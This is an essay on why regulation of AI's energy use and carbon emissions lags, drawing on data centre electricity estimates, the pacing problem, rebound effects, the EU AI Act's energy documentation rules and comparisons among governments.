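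Later data gave a better reason for caution. In *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (2020), Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues found that the world's data centres used 194 TWh in 2010 and 205 TWh in 2018, only 6% more. The number of compute instances, a measure of how much computing they did, rose to 6.5 times its 2010 level over the same period. A legislator who had assumed in 2010 that electricity use would grow as fast as computing would have expected about 1,260 TWh in 2018, about six times the real figure.

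Koomey, a co-author, gives the reasons in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (2020). Servers became about four times as energy-efficient, operators needed only a fifth as many servers for each workload, and average PUE fell by a quarter. Together with more efficient storage, these changes cut the energy per compute instance by about 20% a year.

The researchers didn't expect efficiency to keep offsetting growth by itself. They calculated that it could hold electricity use roughly constant through one more doubling of computing, if policymakers and industry kept pushing for it. Computing doubled about every three years from 2010 to 2018, and at that pace the next doubling would have been complete around 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. The researchers also called for efficiency standards and better data collection. According to Tasoff's *The World's Data Plan* (2020),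 they warned industry and government against complacency. Citing their paper as a reason to leave data centres alone therefore contradicts what they recommended.

The flat period is now over. The rise from 205 TWh in 2018 to the IEA's figure of 485 TWh for 2025 implies growth of about 13% a year, compared with less than 1% a year between 2010 and 2018. The two counts may not cover the same equipment, but that is unlikely to explain a change of this size. Data centres' share of US electricity use rose from about 2% in 2020 to 4.4% in 2023, according to Koomey's *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts* (2026).

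Koomey still urges caution about future demand. Developers may have requested more grid connections than they need or filed duplicate requests for the same project. If so, a utility that adds up all the requests will overestimate demand. Koomey (2025), in *New report out today*, gives other reasons for caution, including improvements in AI's efficiency, unpredictable demand for AI services and limits on how many chips and servers factories can make. Growth is also uneven, as Koomey showed in an August 2026 talk in Ohio, *My keynote address for the Ohio Manufacturers' Association*. Only one of the state's four major utility areas had seen significant growth in demand in recent years.

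Industry funded some of this work. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, paid for the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (2025), which Koomey co-wrote. Koomey also acknowledges funding from Amazon, Microsoft and the chip company AMD for other projects. It isn't obvious which way such funding would bias a forecast, since low figures may reassure regulators and high ones may help attract investors and new power stations.

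Koomey's 2026 advice is for regulators and utilities planning for future demand. A gas plant built for a data centre that never opens is an expensive mistake and hard to reverse. Doubt about demand forecasts is a good reason not to build that plant, but a much weaker reason not to require efficient cooling in the data centres that do open.

The uncertainty of 2026 also differs from the mistakes of 1999. Mills was wrong about how much electricity computers were using at the time, and measurements refuted him. Nobody now claims that the IEA's figure for 2025 is several times too high. The IEA's outlook has also been fairly stable. In April 2026 it kept close to its projection of a year earlier, and by November its figure for 2030 had risen only slightly, to about 1,000 TWh, according to Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*. A stable forecast can still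 be wrong, but a government that had waited since April 2025 for the forecast to change would have seen little difference.

### How much carbon in 2030?

Forecasts of emissions are less certain than forecasts of electricity use, because they also depend on how the electricity is generated. The Shift Project's range for 2030 is 630 to 920 million tonnes, and Obono attributes its width to assumptions about climate policy. Emissions would be at the low end if governments keep their climate commitments and at the high end if the move to clean energy runs into trouble.

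So the gap of 290 million tonnes depends largely on what governments do, though it looks like a gap in scientific knowledge. Waiting might settle a question about something that already exists, but it will not narrow this gap in the same way, because a minister who delays is waiting for other ministers' decisions and, in part, his own.

The IEA forecasts that emissions will grow by 70% by 2030, according to Kitson. Applied to The Shift Project's figure of 400 million tonnes for 2025, that growth would give 680 million, towards the low end of The Shift Project's range. The IEA's total would be much smaller, at roughly 300 million tonnes, if it still starts from the 175 million implied by its earlier projection of a doubling to 350 million in 2035. The two organisations therefore disagree by a factor of two or more about the amount of emissions, but much less about how fast they are growing.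 Since the IEA also expects electricity use to double, its forecast already includes a fall of about a sixth from 2025 in the carbon emitted per unit of electricity.

Projections for AI alone vary more widely. Şimşek's *Information is Physical* cites a study by Desroches and colleagues which found that companies' electricity use for AI could grow about 24-fold by 2030 if they adopt generative models widely. The IEA projects that consumption by AI-focused data centres will triple from its 2025 level. These figures differ in starting point and scope, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but a legislator could use them to support almost any policy. Inria, in its evidence to Obono, advised against any extrapolation from current trends because innovation in these models is constant.

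Still, neither The Shift Project nor the IEA expects data centres' emissions to fall by 2030, and even the low end of The Shift Project's range is 58% above the 2025 level. The 30% in the example is therefore misleading for carbon, because the harm is close to certain. Whether it is large enough to justify the cost of a particular rule is still an open question. Where it clearly is, waiting costs 10 + L instead of 10 and has no advantage.

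### Why politicians may neglect distant harm anyway

Even a careful government gives less weight to harm in the future than to the same harm today. Economists do this by discounting:

value today = future harm ÷ (1 + r)^t

Here r is the annual discount rate and t is the number of years until the harm occurs. A certain harm of 40 in thirty years counts as 22 today at a rate of 2%, and as 5 at a rate of 7%, so a rule that costs 10 now is worth having at 2% but not at 7%. The earlier example is even more sensitive to discounting, because the expected harm of 12 is only slightly more than the cost of the rule. At 2%, acting now is better than never acting only if the harm is no more than about nine years away. At 7%, the limit is less than three years.

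Governments can reasonably discount future harms because money can earn a return in the meantime and future generations may be richer and better able to cope. The main objection is that a person's suffering matters just as much if it happens later. Şimşek similarly argues that AI regulation should not shift long-term burdens on to future populations. Either way, discounting is a deliberate judgement that a government can publish and defend.

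Elections can lead politicians to discount future harms far more steeply than a 2% annual discount rate would. At that rate, a harm five years away counts 91% as much as the same harm today, but a politician who thinks only about an election in four years gives it no weight.

The problem is worse because the costs of regulation fall on a few companies while the benefits are spread across many people. Imagine a rule that costs five companies €20 million each and brings benefits worth €5 each to 40 million people, some of them not yet adults. The benefits are twice the costs. But each company has a good reason to hire lobbyists, and hardly anybody will change their vote over €5, particularly if it arrives after the next election. A politician who blocks the rule can also point to a new data centre, which is easier to show voters than damage that didn't happen.

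The political scientist Alan Jacobs studied this problem in *Governing for the Long Term* (2011), mainly through the history of pensions in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States. Jacobs found that elected governments sometimes impose costs now for benefits much later, as Canada did in the 1990s when it raised pension contributions to build up a fund. They are more likely to do so if they don't expect voters to punish them at the next election, if they believe the long-term benefits will materialise, and if institutions help them overcome opposition from the groups that would pay. Uncertainty about AI's footprint weakens belief in the long-term benefits of regulating it, so doubts about the evidence and politicians' focus on the short term reinforce each other.

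Mark Carney argued that the problem also affects officials who don't face elections. In his 2015 speech on the "tragedy of the horizon", he said the worst effects of climate change lie beyond the business cycle, the political cycle and the horizon of central banks, which look two or three years ahead for monetary policy and perhaps a decade for financial stability. By the time climate change becomes urgent for these institutions, it may be too late to prevent much of it.

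Some evidence from AI fits this account. du Toit (2025), in *Artificial intelligence, the earth system, and the law*, finds that AI laws generally concentrate on matters of direct concern to people, such as cybersecurity, disinformation and jobs. The British government's 2023 White Paper on AI listed risks to safety, privacy and fairness but explicitly left sustainability out of its proposed framework. Risks from biased or manipulative AI were also uncertain when legislators began to deal with them, so uncertainty alone can't explain the difference. One explanation is that politicians can name the victims of biased AI, such as a person refused a job. The British government, however, said it left sustainability out because it expected regulators to follow existing environmental law.

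Companies have also given up long-term goals for short-term ones. Arcep reports that large digital companies have lowered their climate targets because the development of generative AI made the original ones unachievable. According to du Toit, Google's emissions have risen by 48% since 2019. A government that relies on such voluntary targets while it waits to regulate is relying on promises that, like its own, can give way to short-term goals.

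However, political short-sightedness alone can't explain why some elected governments have regulated and others haven't, since all of them face voters within a few years. Germany and the United States both hold their main national elections every four years, yet Germany capped the PUE of new data centres in 2023 and the United States has no comparable federal limit. The difference must have another cause, such as how organised the opposition is or how much a country expects to earn from AI.

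### Precaution and buildings that last thirty years

The usual reply to both arguments is the precautionary principle. In the version governments adopted at the 1992 Rio Earth Summit, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The EU's treaties also contain the principle, and du Toit points to another treaty article that requires the EU to integrate environmental protection into all its policies. Yet the AI Act does not explicitly list ecological damage as a reason to classify an AI system as high-risk.

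The OECD describes quasi-option value as a more formal version of precaution. It notes that climate policy involves two irreversible risks, spending money on unnecessary action and allowing warming that action would have prevented. Under the precautionary principle, a government should take the warming into account, but the principle doesn't specify how much to spend on preventing it. The principle also applies only to serious or irreversible damage, and data centres cause a small share of the world's emissions. A sceptic can argue that this share is not serious in itself, but almost any industry could make the same argument, and their combined emissions would still be dangerous.

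The stronger reply is that data centres last for decades. According to Obono, they have a working life of around thirty years, so one that opens in 2027 may still be running in 2057. Suppose its computers draw 70 megawatts on average and its design gives it a PUE of 1.4 when 1.2 was possible. The extra 14 megawatts add up to 123 gigawatt-hours a year and 3.7 terawatt-hours over thirty years, about what 360,000 average American homes use in one year. The operator could improve the cooling later, but that usually costs more than getting it right at the start, and moving the building away from a dry region or a coal-fired grid is practically impossible.

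Building data centres creates political commitments that can last as long as the buildings. Şimşek argues that regulation has historically tended to follow and legitimise technologies that were already in place. As polluting industry expanded in nineteenth-century France, for example, the authorities increasingly stopped treating damage to air and water as a violation of something held in common and left the victims to seek compensation in court. AI companies are putting their infrastructure in place quickly. Five large technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, mostly because of the data centre boom, and the IEA expects that to rise by another 75% in 2026. Every new site adds owners, lenders, employees and local tax offices with a reason to oppose later rules.

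L, the harm locked in by delay, therefore varies greatly between rules. A company may replace a model within a year or two, so a government that waits two years to limit models' energy use loses two years of savings but can still apply the limit to nearly all later models. Option value gives it a fair case for waiting, provided it collects data in the meantime. The case for waiting is poor for rules on where data centres are built and how they are cooled. If electricity use doubles between 2025 and 2030, as the IEA projects, and most of the growth comes from new sites, a design standard introduced in 2030 will miss about half of the capacity then in use, and much of that will run until the 2050s.

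## The third explanation: the technology changes faster than rules

Models are replaced quickly, which limits the harm done by a late rule but can also make an early rule obsolete before it applies. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy used by Gemini's median text prompt fell by a factor of 33 in the year to May 2025, to 0.24 Wh, so it must have been about 8 Wh a year earlier. The cap of 1 Wh per chatbot request discussed earlier would therefore have ruled out a typical prompt in May 2024 but made no difference to one in May 2025, and few legislatures can draft and pass a law in that time.

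### Too early, then too late

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, uses the term "pacing problem" for the gap that opens when technology changes faster than law. In a 2011 book, he argued that the gap exists because many laws assume the technology they cover will stay much as it is, and because legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower at updating those laws.

David Collingridge described a harder version of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society could change it easily but can't foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, too much depends on the technology to change it easily. One of his examples was a British royal commission in the 1900s, which thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. The government could tackle the dust, but nobody could yet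 predict the more serious consequences with enough confidence to act on them.

Collingridge's dilemma weakens the case for waiting until more is known. Knowledge and lock-in tend to arrive together, because both come from widespread use.

AI models only partly fit the dilemma. A 33-fold fall in a year suggests that companies can still change how their models work, so the models are not very entrenched. Data centres are entrenched, and the search engines and office programs that rely on AI are increasingly so. The bigger difficulty with models is that knowledge about them goes out of date. In *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI*, a review of 75 studies, Bahi, Ourici and Gasmi (2026) consider even reviews from 2022 and 2023 partly obsolete. A policy brief from ENS-PSL, the École normale supérieure in Paris, gives the speed of change and companies' restrictions on data as reasons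 why so little is known about AI's footprint.

Inria said in its evidence to Obono that "laws, regulation and standards struggle to keep up with the pace of innovation" when a technology needs no authorisation to reach the market. Whether to require authorisation is a legal choice, though. Drug research also moves quickly, but a company can't sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it, which gives the regulator some control over the pace. Part of the gap between AI and the law exists because governments let companies release models without prior approval.

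### From training to agents

Strubell and colleagues' 2019 estimate covered training, which was also the focus of most of the debate for some years. Bahi and colleagues list an estimate of 1,287 megawatt-hours for training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Ritchie cites 0.31 TWh (310,000 megawatt-hours) for Grok 4, about 240 times as much.

Inference can eventually use more energy than even a large training run. *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (Ebert, Alder et al., 2024) cites measurements of BLOOM, a family of open models from 2022. Depending on the model's size, it took 200 million to 500 million requests to use as much energy as training had. A service with ChatGPT's estimated 2.5 billion requests a day would reach that number in two to five hours. If each request used the 0.34 Wh that Altman gave, the same service would take about a year to use as much energy as Grok 4's training.

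The energy needed for an answer then changed with the arrival of reasoning models. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely used one, in September 2024, six weeks after the EU's AI Act entered into force. Businesses' use of reasoning models rose 320-fold between 2024 and 2025, according to a figure in Ebert and colleagues' 2026 paper, though it started from almost nothing.

The AI Energy Score project measures how much electricity publicly available AI models use. For each task, such as generating text or images, it runs the models through the same 1,000 inputs on the same type of Nvidia chip. Its December 2025 results were the first to include reasoning models, which used on average 30 times as much energy as models without reasoning. Some used 150 to 700 times as much as the base model they came from. Across all tasks, the ratio between the highest and lowest energy use in the ranking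 rose from about 62,000 in February 2025 to about 343,000 in December.

The benchmark doesn't batch requests, but its ratios are probably more reliable than its absolute figures, because both kinds of model ran under the same conditions. Estimates by Jegham and colleagues and by Oviedo and colleagues also show increases, though smaller ones of 13 to 18 times.

Most of the increase comes from length. Ebert and colleagues report that reasoning models generated between 300 and 800 times as many tokens as their counterparts. If energy per answer and tokens per answer both rise by a factor of several hundred, energy per token hardly changes. This is a problem for rules based on energy or emissions per token. The Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity for AI and EU AI Act Environmental Compliance* (2026), for instance, proposes emissions per token as the unit for language models.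 By that measure, a reasoning model could score about the same as its base model while emitting hundreds of times as much per answer. For agents, the foundation proposes emissions per completed workflow, which would capture the extra length.

Agents are the latest change, and the evidence on them is weaker. Bahi and colleagues estimate that an agent can use one to several orders of magnitude more energy than a single answer, depending on how often it calls models and other tools. They based this on published figures and made no measurements of their own. A rough calculation shows why the range is so wide. The IEA assumes four to six calls per task, which would use 1.4 to 2 Wh in total at 0.34 Wh each. If every call went to a reasoning model that used 18 Wh, the outside estimate for GPT-5, the task would use 72 to 108 Wh, more than 200 times as much as a typical query.

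Simon Couch estimates that a day of heavy work with a coding agent is equivalent to 4,400 typical queries. At 0.34 Wh per query, that comes to 1.5 kilowatt-hours, or about 5% of the electricity an average American home uses in a day. This is one user's estimate, and regulators have no comparable figure for agents in general. According to Bahi and colleagues, existing measurement tools cover training and single answers, but not the loops in which an agent checks its work, calls a tool and tries again.

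A law about chatbot requests would not cover other uses of AI, such as generating video. Coca-Cola's marketing department reportedly generated 70,000 trial videos with AI for a 2025 Christmas advertisement. Ebert and colleagues, who mention the case, found no disclosure of the energy used.

### Cheaper prompts and higher totals

If efficiency can improve 33-fold in a year, it is tempting to conclude that the problem will solve itself. Google's figure for carbon is even better, a 44-fold fall per prompt. But it describes the median text prompt, so it says little about long answers, images or agents, and total energy depends on volume as well:

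total energy = number of requests × average energy per request

The rebound effect occurs when greater efficiency increases use, which cancels some or all of the saving. Suppose a service uses 100 gigawatt-hours a year and its developer halves the energy per request. If the number of requests stayed the same, the service would use 50 gigawatt-hours. If lower costs lead to 40% more requests, it uses 70, and the rebound has cancelled 20 of the 50 gigawatt-hours saved. If requests more than double, the service uses more energy than before. Economists call that outcome the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who described it for coal in 1865.

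A rebound can happen when developers cut prices, lift limits on free accounts or add AI to products where it used to cost too much. At 8 Wh each, AI summaries for all of the roughly 5 trillion Google searches made in 2025 would have used 40 TWh, about 8% of what the world's data centres consumed that year. At 0.24 Wh each, they would have used 1.2 TWh. The improvement makes each summary much cleaner, but also makes it affordable to produce summaries for people who only want a link.

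It is hard to establish whether the rebound has outweighed the savings. Ebert and colleagues point out that Google and Mistral have published figures per prompt but not the number of prompts. Outsiders therefore can't calculate the total for either service. Ebert and colleagues do cite Google's report that its direct emissions and those from the energy it buys had risen by 241% since 2019, despite more efficient hardware and software. (The 48% rise that du Toit cites also includes suppliers' emissions.) But only growth caused by efficiency gains counts as rebound, and some of the increase would have happened without them, because AI became more capable and companies switched it on by default.

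Obono writes that growth in use has regularly absorbed and exceeded efficiency gains in digital technology. "Exceeded" is too strong for 2010 to 2018, when efficiency gains in data centres almost kept up with the growth in computing, though they didn't reduce total energy use.

Commercial incentives now favour both saving energy and increasing the use of AI. ADEME told Obono that each request costs an AI company money, so the company has a reason to save energy. But current investment depends on a huge increase in use, and chipmakers and cloud companies need customers for the capacity they are building. Nvidia's share price fell sharply when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that it described as far more efficient than American ones, apparently because investors expected efficiency to reduce demand for chips. Yet electricity use in AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025,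 according to the IEA.

The falling footprint per prompt and the rising total footprint are equally awkward for legislators. A limit per prompt soon stops having any effect, while the total, which is what affects the climate and the grid, keeps growing.

### The AI Act's line on energy

The EU's AI Act shows how these changes affect a law. Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model, one that can perform a wide range of tasks, to keep technical documentation up to date. The provider must give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. *Annex XI*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires the documentation to include the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". A provider that doesn't know the figure may estimate it from the computing resources used.

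The act doesn't specify whether this includes inference. Ebert and colleagues (2024) concluded that the energy item covers only development, because it belongs to a list of information about "the process for the development". But the wording also supports a broader reading. The preceding item is limited to computing resources used "to train the model", while the energy item has no such restriction. The list also covers the tools needed to build the model into other products, which happens after development.

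The same paper suggested another way to cover inference. Providers must give technical information to companies that build products on their models, and this could include the computing resources that each answer requires. Those companies would then report how many answers their products generate, perhaps as a monthly total. Multiplying the two figures would give the total computing resources used for inference.

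The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the act, takes the broader view in a footnote, which counts energy used in inference as part of the "energy consumption of the model". But on the code's form, companies report energy only for training, in megawatt-hours. For inference, they report the amount of computation in a benchmark task that they describe themselves, such as generating 100,000 tokens on 64 chips. According to the code, this is because inference energy depends on more than the model.

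That is true, since it also depends on how busy the server is. But the benchmark also misses that reasoning models can use far more tokens per answer. A reasoning model and its base model need roughly the same computation to generate 100,000 tokens, so their forms would look almost identical, even though the reasoning model may use those tokens on a handful of answers and the base model on hundreds.

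A company may also enter "N/A" for training energy if it can't estimate the figure because its cloud or hardware supplier hasn't provided critical information, as long as it specifies what is missing. Ebert and colleagues (2026) add that companies can leave the code and demonstrate compliance in another way, particularly if they think the code requires more than the act does.

Other omissions have little to do with how fast the technology changes. The act requires documentation of computing resources, but not energy, for high-risk AI systems such as those used in hiring. Most open-source models are exempt. The act doesn't require reporting of water use or emissions either.

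Fast technical change also does not fully explain the uncertainty about emissions from inference. By 2022, well before negotiators agreed on the act in December 2023, researchers at Meta had published figures showing that some of the company's deployed models caused more emissions in use than in training. Reasoning models are a better example of the pacing problem, because they were released to the public only after the act became law.

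### Enforceable, but without a method

The duty to document energy use has applied to new models since August 2025, and models released earlier have until August 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission gained the power to enforce this duty on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Amendments to the act in July 2026 delayed the rules for high-risk systems but did not roll back anything already in force, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August.

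There is still no common way of measuring in December 2026. The act allows the Commission to set one through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that doesn't require a new law. Euronews (2024) reported that an AI Office official said in November 2024 that the delegated act would follow once a method existed. The Commission has also requested technical standards on energy. These have not been delivered, so the detailed documentation requirements remain undefined, according to *Energy and resource efficiency* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. The Commission's progress report on the standards is due in August 2028, four years after the act entered into force.

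In early 2026 the Commission included energy reporting among its lower priorities for the year. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) attributes this to an internal note and adds that the lower-priority items might still go ahead. Preparatory work continued. A consultation that closed in May asked companies how to measure energy use in both training and inference, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*. It was also meant to help design an energy label for AI, though the Commission lacks a legal basis for one under the act, according to MLex's *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system*.

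Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, argued that the code's "N/A" option contradicts the act and complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates the EU's institutions (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*). The Commission said it could only judge whether the code as a whole was adequate (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). The inquiry ended on 8 October 2026. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho encouraged the Commission to meet the act's aims on energy data (European Ombudsman, 2026, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*).

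The delay in setting a method partly fits the pacing explanation, because the experts have to define a unit that works for chatbots, reasoning models and agents. But training energy is a more stable quantity, and the Commission could have set a method for that alone.

### How much a narrow reading would miss

The narrowest reading of the act would cover only the final training run, which produces the released model. Ebert and colleagues cite an estimate of OpenAI's 2024 computing budget that suggests what each reading would leave out.

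| What the rule covers | Share of the budget covered | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 5.7% | 94.3% |
| Final training runs and all research and development | 70.2% | 29.8% |
| Everything, including inference | 100% | None |

These figures measure one company's budget, not its electricity use, and cover a year when reasoning models had barely arrived. However, an estimate of energy use gives a similar result. Suppose a model takes 0.31 TWh to train, like Grok 4, and then serves users for two years at 1 to 2 TWh a year, a plausible level for ChatGPT in 2025. A rule that counted only the final training run would miss between 87% and 93% of the electricity, and more if experiments and failed runs were included in the total.

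The narrow reading has practical advantages. A final run has a start and an end, its energy use doesn't change afterwards, and the developer usually knows which machines it used. Research, by contrast, serves several models at once, so any division of its energy among them is partly arbitrary, and inference may take place on other companies' servers. The final run's energy use was the easiest quantity to regulate, and early research had also made it prominent, much as dust from untarred roads was the prominent early concern in Collingridge's example.

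### What the pacing problem predicts

If technical change is the main obstacle, rules that depend on a particular technique should fail soon after they take effect, because companies would comply while the footprint grew in ways the rules did not cover. The AI Act may contain an example outside its energy provisions. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, but this threshold does not count the computation a reasoning model uses to answer. LexisNexis lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026, two years after the act entered into force.

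Lawmakers who expect this would hold back from regulating models and concentrate on things that change more slowly, such as buildings, cooling systems and power supplies. Rules for data centres would also come first if missing data were the obstacle, but limits on models should then follow within a few years of regulators getting good figures. If the obstacle is the speed of change, lawmakers would hesitate even with good figures, because this year's may not describe next year's models.

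Rapid technical change should also affect every other rule for the same models. Rules on safety testing, copyright and transparency all have to cover reasoning models and agents too. If lawmakers regulate those matters in detail but give energy only a single line in an annex, the pace of change can't be the whole reason energy rules lag.

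## The rival explanations: political choice, or no need for special rules

Every government faces missing data, distant harms and fast technical change, yet governments have responded very differently. Critics conclude from this that the lag is a political choice, and that a government that wanted to limit AI's footprint could have done more by now. Others doubt that there is much of a lag, because they think carbon prices, energy law and pollution permits already deal with the harm, whatever people use the electricity for.

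### Four governments, similar obstacles

Ebert and colleagues compared eleven jurisdictions: ten governments and the international framework. For each, they asked whether the rules are mandatory, whether they apply to facilities or models, and how ambitious they are. They discuss four governments at length.

| | Are the rules binding? | What they cover | Ambition | Renewable electricity, 2024 | Net-zero target |
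|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Mandatory reporting, no binding limits | Data centres and, in part, models | Mixed | 48% | 2050 |
| United States (federal) | Voluntary, apart from general environmental law | Data centres, as industrial sites | Falling | 23% | None |
| China | Mandatory efficiency standards, no public reporting | Data centres | Rising | 34% | 2060 |
| Japan | Mandatory reporting, voluntary coordination on AI | Data centres | Moderate | 23% | 2050 |

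China mostly acts through planning. Since 2021 its "Eastern Data, Western Computing" plan has steered energy-intensive data centres towards the resource-rich west, and in July 2024 the government added an action plan for making them greener. Japan revised its Energy Conservation Act in 2022. Companies that use more than a certain amount of energy, including data centre operators, must disclose their consumption and their plans to reduce it, and the government can fine those that don't comply.

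Japan requires data centres to report but the American federal government doesn't, even though the two countries' electricity is equally renewable and both governments want a bigger AI industry. Japanese officials have no better way of measuring a chatbot's energy use than American officials, who also have most of the leading AI companies within reach of their courts.

In February 2024 Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill that would have ordered a federal study of AI's environmental effects, convened experts to work out how to measure them, and set up a system for voluntary reporting. Ebert and colleagues noted in their 2024 paper that the bill contained no binding rules for industry. Congress let it lapse in January 2025. If missing data were the main obstacle for Congress, a bill to collect some should have been an easy first step.

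India's case is similar. A 2001 law lets the central government classify businesses as energy-intensive and set efficiency standards for them, but the government has not yet designated data centre operators under its rules on renewable energy use. Brazil gets 87% of its electricity from renewable sources, but it still made new tax breaks for data centres conditional on using only renewable power.

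This is good evidence that politics matters for data centres, but much weaker evidence that it matters for models, because nine of the ten governments have no model-level disclosure rule and the tenth, the EU, has a narrow one. Governments as different as China's, Brazil's and Britain's all leave the same gap, so a shared obstacle is at least as plausible as ten separate decisions to favour growth. Some of the variation also predates AI. Japan first passed its energy conservation law in 1979, after the oil shocks, so extending it to data centres took less political effort than a new law would take in the United States.

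### What the European Parliament wanted

The AI Act allows a closer test, because the same legislators dealt with several kinds of harm from the same models. The Commission's 2021 proposal left environmental impact to voluntary codes of conduct, according to *The EU AI Act and environmental protection*, an April 2024 commentary from the Heinrich Böll Foundation. The Parliament wanted much more, and adopted its own version on 14 June 2023. Its official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, gives the vote as 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions. The vote covered the whole package, so it doesn't show how many members cared about energy.

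The European Parliament's amended version of the *AI act* placed several environmental duties on providers of "foundation models", roughly what the final act calls general-purpose AI models. Most of these duties disappeared in the negotiations between the Parliament, the Commission and the Council, which represents national governments.

| Subject | Parliament's text, June 2023 | Final act |
|---|---|---|
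| Measuring energy | Build models so that they can log energy and resource use over their whole life cycle | Document known or estimated energy consumption |
| Reducing energy | Use standards to cut energy use, resource use and waste | No duty; the Commission requests standards |
| Environmental risk | Identify, reduce and mitigate foreseeable risks | No explicit duty |
| Users of high-risk systems | Assess environmental impact and plan how to mitigate it | No explicit duty |
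| Open-source models | Included | Mostly exempt |

The Parliament's rule for users of high-risk systems was the toughest. An organisation that couldn't produce a detailed plan to mitigate the harms it had identified would have had to refrain from using the system. But the rule applied only to high-risk uses such as hiring, so it would not have covered most use of chatbots.

The duty to reduce energy use was weaker than it looks, because under the Parliament's text it would not have applied until the relevant standards were published. Those standards are still unpublished, so nobody would have to comply yet even if that text had been adopted in full. The requirement to build in measurement had no such condition, so removing it probably made more difference.

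In a project funded by the German Environment Agency, Gailhofer, Führ and Gröger (2023, *The European Parliament's amendments to the AI Act*) concluded that the new requirements were technically feasible and proportionate. They wrote that methods for measuring and reducing energy use were "already established or in sight". Their conclusion is evidence against the view that the rules were dropped because data were missing, though the long wait for standards suggests that "in sight" was optimistic. Gailhofer later said in the Öko-Institut's *Ally or adversary?* that the adopted version "contains barely any binding provisions of relevance to the environment".

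The negotiators met behind closed doors, so the reasons for each deletion are hard to establish. One public clue is a joint paper from November 2023 in which France, Germany and Italy, worried about Europe's ability to compete in AI, opposed binding rules for foundation models and called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". This only partly supports the political explanation, because the three governments objected to rules on foundation models in general. The final law still included binding duties on safety and copyright but dropped most of the environmental ones.

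Gailhofer and colleagues had pointed out two months earlier that there is often no obvious person or group to raise the alarm about environmental risks. If that is why the energy rules were easier to give up in negotiations, both distance from the harm and politics contributed to the outcome.

### A number for systemic risk

The final act does set a numerical threshold for a different uncertain harm, systemic risk, at 10^25 training operations. Providers of models above that threshold must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. In 2023 nobody knew how likely such models were to cause a disaster, and the models were changing as fast as their energy use.

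Legislators dealt with that by choosing an imperfect number. The European Commission's online edition of *Article 51* says the Commission must update the number when technical progress makes this necessary. Legislators were less demanding about energy. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the Commission may set methods for measuring energy use but does not have to. The same article requires providers to publish a summary of their training content, but their energy documentation goes only to authorities, and usually only on request.

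Critics can fairly ask why uncertainty and fast technical change prevented one kind of rule and not the other. But the threshold triggers duties rather than limiting how much computing a company may use, so the environmental equivalent would be a threshold above which a provider must measure and try to reduce its energy use. The Parliament proposed something close to this.

Legislators had enough information to write one. Suppose each AI chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling (illustrative but realistic numbers). Then:

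10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 6.9 million chip-hours

6.9 million hours × 1.4 kW ≈ 9.7 gigawatt-hours

A training threshold of 10 gigawatt-hours would therefore have covered roughly the same models as the act's own threshold. Engineers could dispute the conversion, but the act already allows estimates of this kind.

The comparison is limited, however, because by the same calculation such a training run emits about 3,300 tonnes of carbon dioxide, at Google's location-based average of 345 grams per kilowatt-hour. Few people would call that a systemic risk. The European Commission says the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies develop. One such model could conceivably contribute to a catastrophe, whereas the environmental harm adds up across many models and billions of requests. A legislator could reasonably worry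 more about the risk of catastrophe.

So the threshold is strong evidence that uncertainty and rapid change don't stop legislators from acting when they think a harm is serious enough, but it doesn't show that they were wrong to rank the environment lower. Legislators could also point out that in 2023 Europe already had many laws on energy and emissions but none on systemic risk from AI.

### Competitiveness, security and sovereignty

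Since early 2025 governments have also cut back rules that already existed. Missing data can hardly explain a decision to collect less of it.

In February 2025, the European Commission proposed narrowing the directives on sustainability reporting and due diligence. Its main argument was competitiveness, and it estimated that its package would save companies about €6 billion a year in administrative costs. The agreement reached that December limits the reporting duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in turnover. It also removes the climate transition plan requirement from the due diligence directive.

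Google and Microsoft are far above those limits. The change matters more for specialist data centre operators, because a data centre employs few people for the electricity it uses. An operator with 300 employees no longer has to report under the directive, however much electricity it uses, although the separate rules for data centres still apply to its buildings.

Euronews reported in November 2025 that the United States was also among the strongest opponents of both directives, calling them unfair to trade relations and too burdensome for business. That month, following complaints from eight civil society organisations, the European Ombudswoman found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared the cuts.

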